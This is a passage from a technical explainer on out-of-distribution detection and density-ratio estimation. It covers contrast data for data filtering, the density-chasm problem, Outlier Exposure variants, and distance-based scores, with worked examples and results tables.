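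For French, the language model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 39.5% without filtering, 40.9% with random pages as contrast data and 41.7% with fluent pages. For Spanish, with a classifier trained on many languages, it was 38.6% with random pages and 38.9% with fluent ones. Turki and colleagues also found that changing only the random seed for the classifier's sample could shift the French result by 0.8 points, as much as the gain from using fluent pages instead of random ones. Fluent pages did better on average in both languages, but any single comparison is weak evidence.

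These differences look tiny beside those for images, but the two kinds of experiment are hard to compare. A language model's accuracy measures a ranking only very indirectly, since two quite different selections of pages might train equally good models. Every page the classifier scored also came from the same web collection as its contrast data, so the experiment included nothing comparable to the noise or the classrooms.

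*MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a text quality filter built on fastText, a simple classifier that represents a document by its words and short phrases. It reports that the filter worked significantly better across domains when the contrast data came from more varied sources. This agrees with the image results, where varied photographs worked far better as contrast data than house numbers did.

Even a varied set of tests covers few of the inputs a user might encounter. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own text detector, for which most plausible kinds of stray input remain untested. The choice of tests can also greatly affect the measured result. If blurred noise had been the only test, the house-number classifier's AUROC would have been 98.9%.

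## Why does collecting more of the same data not help?

Collecting more data of the same kind, such as another million street scenes, brings the classifier closer to the ideal score, but extremely slowly if the two datasets are far apart. It also doesn't change the ideal score itself, which can be higher far from the target data than among them.

### A task that is too easy

Suppose the target data follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and the contrast data follow one with mean −4 and standard deviation 1. The log density ratio is 8x, so the true slope is 8.

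The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of log p(x)/q(x) over the target data. Here x averages 4, so the divergence is 8 · 4 = 32 nats (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). At a typical target example, the target distribution is therefore e³², or about 80 trillion, times as dense as the contrast distribution.

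A logistic regression with an offset of 0 has only one parameter, its slope. For each of several slopes, the table gives the average logistic loss with infinite data and the average logit of the target data.

| Slope | Average loss | Average logit of target data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0024 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.00020 | 16 |
| 8, the true slope | 0.00009 | 32 |
| 16 | 0.00013 | 64 |

The true slope has the lowest loss, but doubling it raises the loss by only 0.00004. Even that difference comes from very rare examples, since only about one target example in 32,000 falls below 0. Without such examples, the loss does not penalise a slope that is too steep. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022) explain in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* that the logistic loss is lowest for a function that gives large positive numbers to one dataset and large negative numbers to the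 other.

With 1,000 examples per class, all 2,000 fall on the correct side of 0 in 94% of draws. In most of the remaining draws some other threshold separates them, so more than 99% of draws are perfectly separable. Without regularisation, the loss on a separable draw keeps falling as the slope grows, so the slope has no finite best value.

A larger sample would eventually include the rare examples that stop this growth, but Choi and colleagues show that, for bell curves centred at m and −m, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with m². One target example in 32,000 falls on the wrong side of 0 when m = 4, and one in 1.6 quadrillion does when m = 8.

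### What sets the size of the score

If the data do not determine the slope, the training procedure does. Suppose the 1,000 examples on each side lie at evenly spaced quantiles of a bell curve, so that the closest ones to the boundary are at 0.71 and −0.71. Minimising the total loss plus w²/2, a common default penalty, gives a slope of 2.6. A penalty 100 times weaker gives 5.4, and one 10,000 times weaker gives 10.3. The true slope lies between the last two, but it can't be identified from the sample. Held-out accuracy doesn't help in choosing the penalty either, because any positive slope puts the boundary at 0 and classifies 99.997% of new examples correctly.

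Without a penalty, the slope depends on when training stops. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Once the slope is steep, the closest examples account for almost all of the remaining loss, and each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 3.2 to the slope.

An input at 20 is 16 standard deviations beyond the target mean. The three penalties give it logits of 52, 108 and 206. With enough data the logit would settle at 160, which is the correct log density ratio and five times the logit of the target mean. Under the default penalty, this input's score would therefore rise as the data accumulated.

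On a single axis, the slope affects only the size of the scores, not their ranking. An embedding has many directions, so the ranking depends on which way the weight vector points. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) describes the known result that, when logistic regression is trained by gradient descent on separable data, the weight vector converges only in direction, towards the boundary with the widest gap between the two datasets. That direction depends on the examples nearest the boundary, so a few unusual photographs can determine how the classifier ranks everything else.

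Embeddings can also be separable when the underlying distributions overlap. Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 examples of 4,000 numbers each, from two classes whose means were 3.5 standard deviations apart. Even an ideal classifier would misclassify about 3% of new examples, yet a flat boundary separated the training examples perfectly. More than half of the examples in the smaller class lay exactly at the edge of the gap between the classes. They found the same pattern in real data, including photographs of dogs and deer (512 numbers each) and film reviews (768 numbers each).

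More data do help in that situation. The two simulated classes diverge by only about 6 nats, and they are separable only by chance, because there are too few examples for so many dimensions. Once the examples outnumber the dimensions by a large enough factor, the best weights become finite. At a divergence of 32 nats, however, the data are separable because the distributions themselves are far apart.

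### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this failure the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, a classifier usually estimated the density ratio well when the divergence was below about 20 nats, but often very badly when it was higher. High-dimensional data easily exceed that level. If two sets of embeddings differ by half a standard deviation in each of 384 independent numbers, their divergence is 48 nats.

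The researchers' simplest example rules out most other explanations for the failure. The target and contrast data are both bell curves centred at 0, with standard deviations of 0.000001 and 1. The classifier has the right form and only one unknown number, so the researchers could find its best value by testing a fine grid of values. Even with 10,000 examples from each distribution, the estimate was far from the true value. The closest contrast example typically lies about 0.0001 from 0, a hundred times the target's standard deviation, and the classifier can put its boundary almost anywhere between the target data and that example. The divergence here is only 13 nats, so the 20-nat figure is a rough guide.

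Rhodes and colleagues found that error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples removes a certain amount of error, going from 1,000 to 10,000 removes only the same amount again. They found the same pattern with two other loss functions, so the logistic loss is not the only cause.

A training loss close to zero is a warning sign that more of the same data will help very little. The image classifiers trained against uniform noise in the previous section had such a loss, so more noise images would have improved them very little.

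### Crossing the gap in steps

Rhodes and colleagues' solution is to replace one easy task with several harder ones. They create intermediate datasets that change gradually from the target data into the contrast data, and train a classifier to tell each dataset from the next. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the intermediate densities, then

p/q = (p/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · (p₂/p₃) · (p₃/q)

and adding up the four logits gives the log ratio between target and contrast. To make an intermediate example, they take a random target example x₀ and a random contrast example x₁ and compute

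√(1 − α²) · x₀ + α · x₁

where α grows from 0 to 1 along the chain. If the two datasets have equal variance, this mixture keeps it.

In the example with N(4, 1) and N(−4, 1), suitable values of α give intermediate means of 2, 0 and −2. Each link then separates two bell curves that are only 2 units apart, with 16% of each on the wrong side of the midpoint. The four logits are 2(x − 3), 2(x − 1), 2(x + 1) and 2(x + 3), which add up to 8x. A thousand examples from each curve are enough to estimate each slope of 2 to within about 5%.

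The chain can need far less data than a single classifier. In the example with the extremely narrow target, it did better with 100 examples than a single classifier did with 100,000. In another test with 320 dimensions, it accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats.

However, the chain depends most on the link trained farthest from the target. At the target mean of 4, the four logits are 2, 6, 10 and 14, and the 14 comes from the last link, whose training data lie around −2 and −4. That link is correct at 4 only because the true log ratio and the model are both linear.

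Rhodes and colleagues noted this mismatch between training and use. It caused no problems in their experiments, which they thought might be because the links shared most of their network, but they asked for further study. Srivastava and colleagues then found a case where it does cause problems. The target is N(−1, 0.1) and the contrast is N(1, 0.2), where the second number is again the standard deviation, and the divergence is about 50 nats. With three intermediate datasets, every link was accurate on its own training data, but the links and their sum were inaccurate on examples from the target and contrast data.

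### One classifier with an extra class

Srivastava and colleagues train a single classifier on all the datasets at once. In its simplest form it has three classes: target, contrast and an auxiliary dataset that overlaps both. If the classes are equally common, the logits h_p, h_q and h_m of the ideal classifier satisfy

log p(x)/q(x) = h_p(x) − h_q(x)

wherever any of the three datasets has positive density. The auxiliary density m cancels out of the difference, but its examples help determine the logits in regions where target and contrast examples are rare.

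For the example above, they drew the auxiliary data from a Cauchy distribution centred at 0, which is bell-shaped but has heavy tails, so extreme values are fairly common. The target diverges from this distribution by 2.7 nats, and the contrast by 2.0 nats. The classifier therefore has to learn two modest differences instead of one of 50 nats. Its estimate of the log ratio was accurate on examples from all three datasets.

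The next table compares the methods on four harder pairs. Each estimate averages the estimated log ratio over target examples and should equal the true divergence.

| Data | True divergence (nats) | Single classifier | Chain | Extra classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(−1, 0.08) against N(2, 0.15) | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| N(−2, 0.08) against N(2, 0.15) | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
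| 320 dimensions | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The first two rows used 100,000 examples, but with only 1,000 the multi-class estimates were still 195 and 347. The single classifier's estimate never exceeded 29, whatever the true value. The multi-class method is less accurate in high dimensions, where its estimate was 20% too high in one case and 10% too low in the other.

The two papers report different results for the chain on the same task, in which a network learns to represent grids of handwritten characters. Rhodes and colleagues report that simple classifiers built on these representations identified the characters with more than 97% accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues got 91% from the chain for grids of four characters and 85% for grids of nine, compared with nearly 100% for their own method.

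The auxiliary data have to suit the problem. A heavy-tailed distribution connects two datasets with different means, but it does not help when the datasets have the same centre and one is a million times narrower than the other. In that case, Srivastava and colleagues mix target and contrast examples. They also suggest checking the classifier's accuracy. The task is probably still too easy if accuracy is above 95% for every class. The estimates are also poor when accuracy is below 50%.

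Choi and colleagues tried another way to bring the datasets together. They train an invertible network that maps both datasets into one bell-shaped distribution, and fit the classifier to the mapped data. The mapping preserves the density ratio but, as Srivastava and colleagues object, it also preserves the divergence. Choi and colleagues got better estimates on a small two-dimensional example, where the divergence was 9 nats. On the four pairs in the table, their method never gave an estimate above 15 nats.

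### Newer estimators

*Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) takes the chain to the limit of infinitely many steps. As a time t runs from 0 to 1, one distribution gradually turns into the other, and the log density at a fixed input x changes. Integrating its rate of change over the whole path gives the log ratio at x, so a network only has to learn that rate.

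Nobody has a formula for the intermediate densities, so Yu and colleagues fix the data example at the end of the path. The intermediate distribution is then a bell curve whose rate of change has a simple formula, and a network trained on these rates learns the overall rate. In a test on bell curves whose means differed by 4 in every dimension, each training step took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 15 for an earlier path method, and the estimates were more accurate. On handwritten digits, a step took 58 milliseconds instead of 347.

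A path can have the same mismatch as a chain. At each time t, the network trains on inputs from the distribution at that time. But to compute the log ratio at one input, the user needs the rate at that input for every t, including times when the distribution has almost no probability near it.

The relative density ratio, which is twice the ideal score, never exceeds 2. Xu and colleagues tested it and the ordinary density ratio on pairs of bell curves, including a pair whose means were 8 apart, using 1,000 examples from each curve. The estimate of the overall gap between the curves was far too small with the ordinary ratio and almost exactly right with the relative ratio.

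The relative ratio is easier to estimate because it barely distinguishes between very large ratios. For N(4, 1) against N(−4, 1), it is already 1.9993 at x = 1 and cannot rise above 2, so an estimator doesn't have to learn whether the ordinary ratio is a thousand or a trillion. This works well for measuring the gap between two datasets. But a user who keeps only the top-scoring inputs still has to compare values extremely close to 2, where tiny errors determine the ranking.

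Another option is to change the loss function. In *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, Zellinger (2024) works out which loss corresponds to each way of weighting errors in the density ratio. The logistic loss gives errors at a ratio of r a weight of 1/(r(1 + r)), so the same small error counts about 5,000 times less at a ratio of 100 than at a ratio of 1. Zellinger constructs losses that put more weight on large ratios, and tests them by using the estimated ratios to choose settings for networks that must work on a new kind of data. Over 484 tasks with text, images and sensor signals, the new losses gave better results on average than earlier ones. They might also help with the high scores that matter in selecting data, but the experiments did not test this.

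### Where the estimates are accurate

These methods differ in where they measure their errors, but none measures them far outside its training data. The divergences in the table above are averages over target examples. Yu and colleagues average the squared error over an equal mixture of the two distributions. Zellinger averages over the contrast data and assumes they cover every region where target data occur. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists intermediate distributions, paths and invertible maps as the recent answers to the density chasm. It notes that all of them need samples from both distributions, which here contain no X-rays.

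Xu and colleagues evaluated their estimates on an even grid from −6 to 6, including places where data were scarce. In one test, the relative ratio had large errors beyond x = 3, so bounding an estimate does not make it correct there.

The furthest-reaching result seems to be a plot by Srivastava and colleagues, in which the multi-class estimate follows the true log ratio from −12 to 12. Target and contrast examples occupy only a small part of that interval, but the auxiliary data cover all of it, and about 5% of Cauchy examples lie outside it. The true log ratio was also a quadratic function, which the classifier could represent exactly. A separate analysis of N(−1, 0.1) against N(1, 0.2) found that the estimate became less certain away from the centres of the two distributions.

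Even a perfect estimate of that ratio would be a poor similarity score. The log ratio is 51 at the target mean of −1, but it peaks at −1.67, where it is 67. That point is almost seven of the target's standard deviations from that mean, on the side away from the contrast data.

The same three-class classifier gives a better score, the probability of the target class. Ideally this is p/(p + q + m), which is 0.96 at −1. At −1.67 it falls to about 0.00000001, because auxiliary examples occur there and target examples almost never do. This works because the auxiliary data fill the space around the target. Filling that space is easy on a line and much harder in an embedding of 384 numbers.

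## Can better contrast data repair the score?

Nobody can collect enough contrast examples to cover every possible image outside an archive of photographs, so the archive's owner has to work with a limited number. Researchers have tried several ways to make those examples more effective.

### Large, varied collections

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed Outlier Exposure in 2018, hoping that a classifier trained to be unsure about enough kinds of unrelated image would also be unsure about new kinds. The method adds a second term to the usual loss:

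L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over target examples + α · average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over contrast examples

Here y is the correct class, u gives every class a probability of 1/K, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to K classes. With ten classes, the loss on a contrast image is 2.3 if the network spreads its probability evenly and 6.1 if it puts 99% on one class.

Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without the Outlier Exposure term, setting α to 0.5. The term improved detection on most of their six sets of unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits. They suggest that digits differ too much from natural images for the contrast data to help.

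Outlier Exposure also made the network less accurate on the ten known classes. Accuracy fell on ordinary test photographs, and it fell by more than 10% on shifted versions of the classes: photographs from two other collections, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage such as snow and motion blur. The extra term trains the network to be unsure about a very wide range of images, and a ship in fog may look more like those images than like the clean ships in the training set.

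Fine-tuning an existing classifier seems to reduce accuracy less, at least on ordinary photographs. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that ten epochs of Outlier Exposure reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 94.8% to 94.5%, while average FPR95 fell from 52% to 14%. They did not measure accuracy on shifted photographs.

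The best results for varied contrast data come from a very narrow target. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained networks on photographs of apple leaves labeled as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The contrast data were only 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, pictures chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. The table gives FPR95.

| Test inputs | No contrast data | Outlier Exposure | Explicit contrast class |
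|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100% | 55.1% | 0% |
| Textures | 94.2% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Flowers | 100% | 84.7% | 0.1% |

Shah treats the explicit contrast class as an upper bound because it uses labelled contrast data, but Outlier Exposure used the same 1,600 images. The network with the extra class started from ImageNet weights, whereas Outlier Exposure adjusted a finished leaf classifier at a low learning rate. The ImageNet weights already included features for cars and flowers. Such features make it fairly easy to tell close-ups of apple leaves from everything else in ordinary photographs, but it would be much harder to do the same for an archive of all animals.

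### Noise with a worst-case search

Hein and colleagues used noise as their contrast data because it doesn't have to be collected and is certain not to contain target images. Half of their noise images had random pixels, and half were training images with the pixels shuffled. They blurred both kinds to give them some of the smoothness of photographs.

Their simpler method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), fills half of each training batch with noise. Each noise image adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the highest class probability, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable. They expected CEDA to need too many samples, because a network can have low confidence on every noise image in its training data and still have high confidence on images close to them.

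ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) therefore replaces the penalty at z with the worst penalty in its neighbourhood:

max L(f, u) over all images u whose pixels each differ from z by at most 0.3

Training approximates this maximum in 40 small steps, each changing the pixels in the direction that raises the network's confidence. The network then trains on the resulting image. This is slow because every step requires another pass through the network. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

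| Test inputs | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

CEDA solved the problem only for the noise itself. ACET also solved it in the region around the noise, even when the search for failures at test time was five times as long as the one in training. Neither method increased the error rate on CIFAR-10.

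CEDA and ACET also lowered confidence on house numbers, which often look like the blurred noise. They changed almost nothing on classrooms and CIFAR-100. But when house numbers were the target data instead, average confidence on classrooms fell from 72% to 36% with CEDA and to 15% with ACET. Hein and colleagues found that confidence is harder to reduce on images whose structure resembles the target data. Noise therefore seems to help most with inputs that are far from the target data or close to the noise.

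ACET does not remove the problem at great distances either. After ACET training, the CIFAR-10 network still became 99.9% confident when a typical noise image was multiplied by 45, compared with 8 after ordinary training. For the CIFAR-100 network, the factor was 9.9 with both methods. Only a change to the model itself, such as a score that must fall with distance, can rule out high confidence far from the training data.

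### Examples near the boundary

Examples that lie between the two datasets stay difficult for the network longer than varied photographs or noise do. They also make the network learn where the target data end, which matters most for near OOD inputs.

Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) makes such examples by blending images pixel by pixel:

x̃ = λ · x_target + (1 − λ) · x_contrast

The label is also a blend. It puts weight λ on the correct class and spreads the remaining 1 − λ evenly over all classes, including the correct one. With ten classes, a blend of 70% fox and 30% street has a label of 0.73 for fox and 0.03 for each of the other nine classes.

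In a two-class version, a blend's target label would be λ, the weight on the target example, and this would determine the slope that separable data leave undetermined. Suppose every target example lies at 4 and every contrast example at −4. A blend with λ = 0.75 lies at 2, and its label corresponds to a logit of 1.1. A logistic regression trained on an even spread of blends learns a slope of about 0.65. But the target data at 4 then get a logit of 2.6, while an input at 20 gets 13. The blends all lie between −4 and 4, so they make the score change gradually in that range but don't affect how points beyond it are ranked.

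The measured benefits are mixed. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, MixOE had almost the same average FPR95 as Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 (13.6% against 13.8%) and a higher, and therefore worse, one on ImageNet (70.1% against 61.9%).

In *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025) blended the network's logits instead of its inputs. On its own, this was worse than MixOE. They then added a penalty for any difference between the blended logits of two images and the logits of the blended image, which helped both methods. For birds, the penalty reduced FPR95 from 3.5% to 0.4% with MixOE and from 12.8% to 0.8% with logit blending, but it also reduced MixOE's accuracy on known birds from 85% to 80%. The test inputs were bird species, aircraft models and butterfly species held out from the same collections, so the experiment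 covers only near OOD.

Blending can work even without contrast data. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) blends the embeddings of two target images from different classes, such as a fox and a horse, and treats the result as an outlier. The method relies on neural collapse, the tendency late in training for each class's embeddings to gather tightly around their mean and for all the class means to lie at about the same distance from a common centre. A blend lies closer to that centre. With ten classes, the midpoint between two class means is two-thirds as far from the centre as the means are. The method trains the network to place outliers at these shorter distances.

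Wang and colleagues aimed the method at near OOD inputs, which often fall between classes, and report results competitive with Outlier Exposure. By construction, every blend lies inside the convex hull of the target embeddings, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. An X-ray whose embedding lies outside that hull is unlike any outlier in training. If it lies far from the centre, the rule that outliers have short distances to the centre wrongly favours classing it as a target.

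For text, a language model can write the outliers. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used Llama 3 for this, then trained a smaller model with an extra class for the generated text. To generate near-OOD text, they included examples of the target data in the prompt. For far-OOD text, Llama 3 first wrote a few examples of another kind of text, such as mathematics problems, then used them as patterns for more. The table gives FPR95 with online comments rated for toxicity as the target data.

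| Test inputs | Confidence, no contrast data | Written outliers | Real outliers of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Programming problems | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Film reviews | 92.3% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Machine-written hate speech | 92.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

Model-written outliers work almost as well as real ones for far OOD, but not for near OOD. On a harder target, a set of questions and answers labelled for harm, detectors trained on model-written outliers let through 56% and 66% of answers from other categories of harm, compared with 22% and 51% for detectors trained on real outliers. The zeros are also less general than they look, because someone had to choose mathematics and programming as subjects before the model could write about them. Abbas and colleagues do report some transfer to a subject nobody had asked for, since a detector trained on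 model-written hate speech and mathematics also caught every programming problem.

### Contrast data from the same source

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses two further weaknesses of large collections. Web images often include some that belong with the target data, and removing them by hand is expensive. The contrast data also usually come from a different dataset, so the network can rely on incidental differences between the two, as with the resized images.

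The method starts with a pool of unlabelled images, both target and non-target, and sorts them using two thresholds on the network's own energy score. Images beyond one threshold join the target data, images beyond the other become contrast data, and the uncertain ones in between are left out of that round of training. The network has to learn from content because images from the same pool can end up on either side.

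If a labelled collection is large enough, the user can divide it into target and contrast data. Shen and colleagues took 100 ImageNet classes as the target data and 800 others as the contrast data, and used this split to test a new method, RecOE. It learns two sets of directions in the embedding, one that captures most of the variation in the target data and one that does the same for the contrast data. An input's score is the amount of its embedding lost when only the contrast directions are kept, minus the amount lost when only the target directions are kept.

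An animal might have a loss of 0.7 under the contrast directions and 0.1 under the target directions, so its score is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, while a street scene might score −0.6. If neither set of directions captures an X-ray, both losses are high and the score is close to 0, which puts the X-ray below the animals. This is an advantage over w·x + b, but it disappears if the network embeds the X-ray along the target directions.

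The results with the divided collection, averaged over four OOD test sets, were:

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on the 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 69.2% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| RecOE | 63.6% | 80.8% | 78.9% |

RecOE is better by FPR95 but worse by AUROC, which also depends on how high OOD images score above the threshold. We can calculate from the two figures that an OOD image that passes the threshold outranks, on average, about 20% of the target photographs under Outlier Exposure and about 29% under RecOE. A user who rejects everything below the threshold would prefer RecOE, but one who keeps only the highest-scoring images might well prefer Outlier Exposure.

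Shen and colleagues conclude that RecOE doesn't depend entirely on diverse contrast data. However, its FPR95 was much lower, at 36%, when the target was all of ImageNet and the contrast data came from ImageNet-21K, a still larger collection. The targets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that a shared source can replace variety in the contrast data.

### Keeping contrast and test data apart

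It helps to draw contrast data from the same source as the target data, but test results are misleading when the contrast and test data share a source. The classifier trained against Tiny Images probably did well on CIFAR-100 partly because those two datasets share a source.

Something similar can happen with separate collections that have gone through the same processing. In Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, Outlier Exposure used Tiny ImageNet, a set of shrunken photographs, as contrast data. Its FPR95 was 0% on shrunken LSUN scenes and 45% on scenes from Places365. Traces of shrinking could explain the difference if the LSUN pictures share them with Tiny ImageNet. Content is unlikely to explain it, because both test sets show places rather than objects.

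*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a stricter protocol, which uses 158 datasets of recordings such as heart signals, sound and body movement. Each dataset in turn is the target, and the others are OOD. Datasets of the same type as the target, such as other heart recordings, count as near OOD, and the rest count as far OOD. A detector tested on near OOD inputs may train only on far contrast data, and vice versa.

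Under this rule, contrast data made little difference. The table gives FPR95 for targets whose recordings each have several channels. The final score is always a version of the Mahalanobis distance, so the contrast data affect only the embedding.

| Training | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| No contrast data | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| With contrast data | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| With contrast data and MixOE | 4.9% | 3.0% |

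The contrast data slightly improved results on near OOD inputs but slightly worsened them on far ones, for which the permitted contrast sets were smaller and less varied. MixOE offset the harm. With confidence as the score, standard Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 76% on near inputs and 69% on far ones.

### How far a finite set reaches

A contrast example lowers the score of inputs that the network treats as similar to it, so its effect can be limited. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an explicit contrast class. The network recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups.

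Much larger contrast sets have gaps too. With ImageNet as the target and ImageNet-21K as contrast data, RecOE accepted 8% of photographs of wild species and 55% of textures. A form of Mahalanobis distance that used no contrast data accepted 50% of the species and 6% of the textures. ImageNet-21K has many categories of plants and animals but few of plain surfaces, which would explain why RecOE did so much better on species than on textures.

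The number of contrast examples needed for full coverage grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Suppose every direction from the target mean must have a contrast example within 60°, which is a loose requirement. If embeddings vary in only 10 dimensions, each example covers about 6% of all directions, so at least 17 are needed. In 384 dimensions, each example covers a much smaller share, and the minimum is more than 10²⁵. Search and blending methods can affect which directions a given set covers first, but they can't lower this minimum.

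Real inputs are far from evenly spread, so a user needs to cover only the directions in which inputs will arrive. If the owner of the archive knows that X-rays may turn up, adding a few hundred to the contrast data would probably fix their scores. Li and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic in many applications, such as driving, where strange inputs are certain to occur but are different each time.

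## Do scores built without contrast data work better?

If no finite contrast set can cover everything outside the target data, the owner of the archive could try a score that needs only the target data, such as the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest target examples or the likelihood under a generative model.

### Three scores

The squared Mahalanobis distance of an embedding x is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

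where μ is the mean of the target embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix. Suppose the embedding has two independent numbers with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The point (3, 0) is then at distance 3 and the point (0, 10) at distance 2, because the target data vary much more in the second direction. If the target data have class labels, the user normally measures the distance to each class mean, with one covariance matrix for all classes, and keeps the smallest. A bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ has a log density of −½D² plus a constant, so this score ranks inputs by density if the embeddings really follow a bell curve.

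The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about shape. It is the distance

d_k(x) = ‖x − x_(k)‖

where x_(k) is the k-th closest target example to x. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd photograph in the archive. A variant, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares how tightly examples are packed around x with how tightly they are packed around its neighbours.

A generative model learns to assign a probability or density to every possible input. Many such models predict an input one piece at a time, so that

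log p(x) = Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

where the pieces x_t are pixel values or words. PixelCNN++ does this for images, and most language models do it for text. A variational autoencoder (VAE) instead compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, which gives an approximate value for log p(x).

### What distance guarantees

A point at distance t from the target mean in direction u has a squared Mahalanobis distance of t² · uᵀΣ⁻¹u. If the target data have some variance in every direction, this grows without limit as the point moves away in any direction. The nearest-neighbour distance grows too, because it is at least t − R when all target examples lie within R of the mean. The points (−10, 0) and (0, 100), which the logistic regression scored at least as high as the target mean, have Mahalanobis distances of 10 and 100.

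Using distance as the score solves the geometric problem, but only for points in the embedding space. If the network gives an X-ray the same embedding as a fox, both get the same distance. A likelihood has no comparable guarantee, because a density has to total 1 but can still peak far from the training data.

The Mahalanobis distance also gives its best possible score to an input exactly at the mean, even though target examples are rarely found there. With 384 independent numbers, nearly all target examples lie about 20 standard deviations from the mean. One could penalise inputs for being unusually close to the mean as well as unusually far from it. Li and colleagues object that such a test of typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. For example, an input at the mean is very untypical if the test measures distance from the mean, but perfectly typical if it measures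 the average of the coordinates.

### What the embedding leaves out

Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and tested it on dogs. The network classified the three known classes with 95% accuracy, but its embeddings of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the target data with an AUROC of 53.7%. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so a contrast classifier on the same embeddings would also have little information for separating them.

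To measure how much error comes from the embedding itself, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from examples of both the target data and the OOD set used in the test. It is a contrast classifier with ideal contrast data. The target was ImageNet, and the OOD sets were textures, wild species and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of categories outside ImageNet's thousand. Li and colleagues attribute the oracle's shortfall from an AUROC of 100% to indistinguishable features. On ImageNet-OOD, the shortfall was still above 5% for the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data.

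The oracle's error is an estimate of the information the embedding has lost, not a strict limit. A Mahalanobis distance can separate a target cloud from OOD inputs that surround it, which a flat boundary can't do. Their claim that this error is irreducible for any method that uses the same features is therefore slightly too strong.

The rest of the error comes partly from irrelevant features. Suppose an embedding has 384 independent numbers with variance 1, and the OOD inputs differ from the target by four standard deviations in one direction. Squared Mahalanobis distances average 384 for target examples and 400 for OOD inputs, but both have a standard deviation of about 28, so the AUROC is only 66%. Using that one direction alone would give 99.5%, because the other 383 directions add noise.

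Li and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. They applied it to target and OOD embeddings together and kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the best Mahalanobis result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For vision transformers, a common type of image network, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

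However, keeping 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and wild species considerably worse. Choosing the right directions therefore requires examples of future inputs, which is the same information that good contrast data would provide.

### Too few examples for the dimensions

The Mahalanobis distance also requires an estimate of Σ, and an embedding of 2,000 numbers has about two million variances and covariances. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, drew training and test examples from the same bell curve. They found that when training examples were scarce, the test examples lay much farther from the fitted model than the training examples did.

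The size of the effect follows from a standard result. With d dimensions and n training examples, squared distances average d for the training examples but roughly d·n/(n − d) for new ones. For d = 2,000 and n = 5,000, the average for new examples is about 3,333. New examples score higher because the training sample happens to vary too little in some directions, and the inverse covariance matrix magnifies any difference there. In the simulation, an OOD input had to be more than 62 units from the model to stand out from new target examples. With 20,000 training examples, 50 units was enough.

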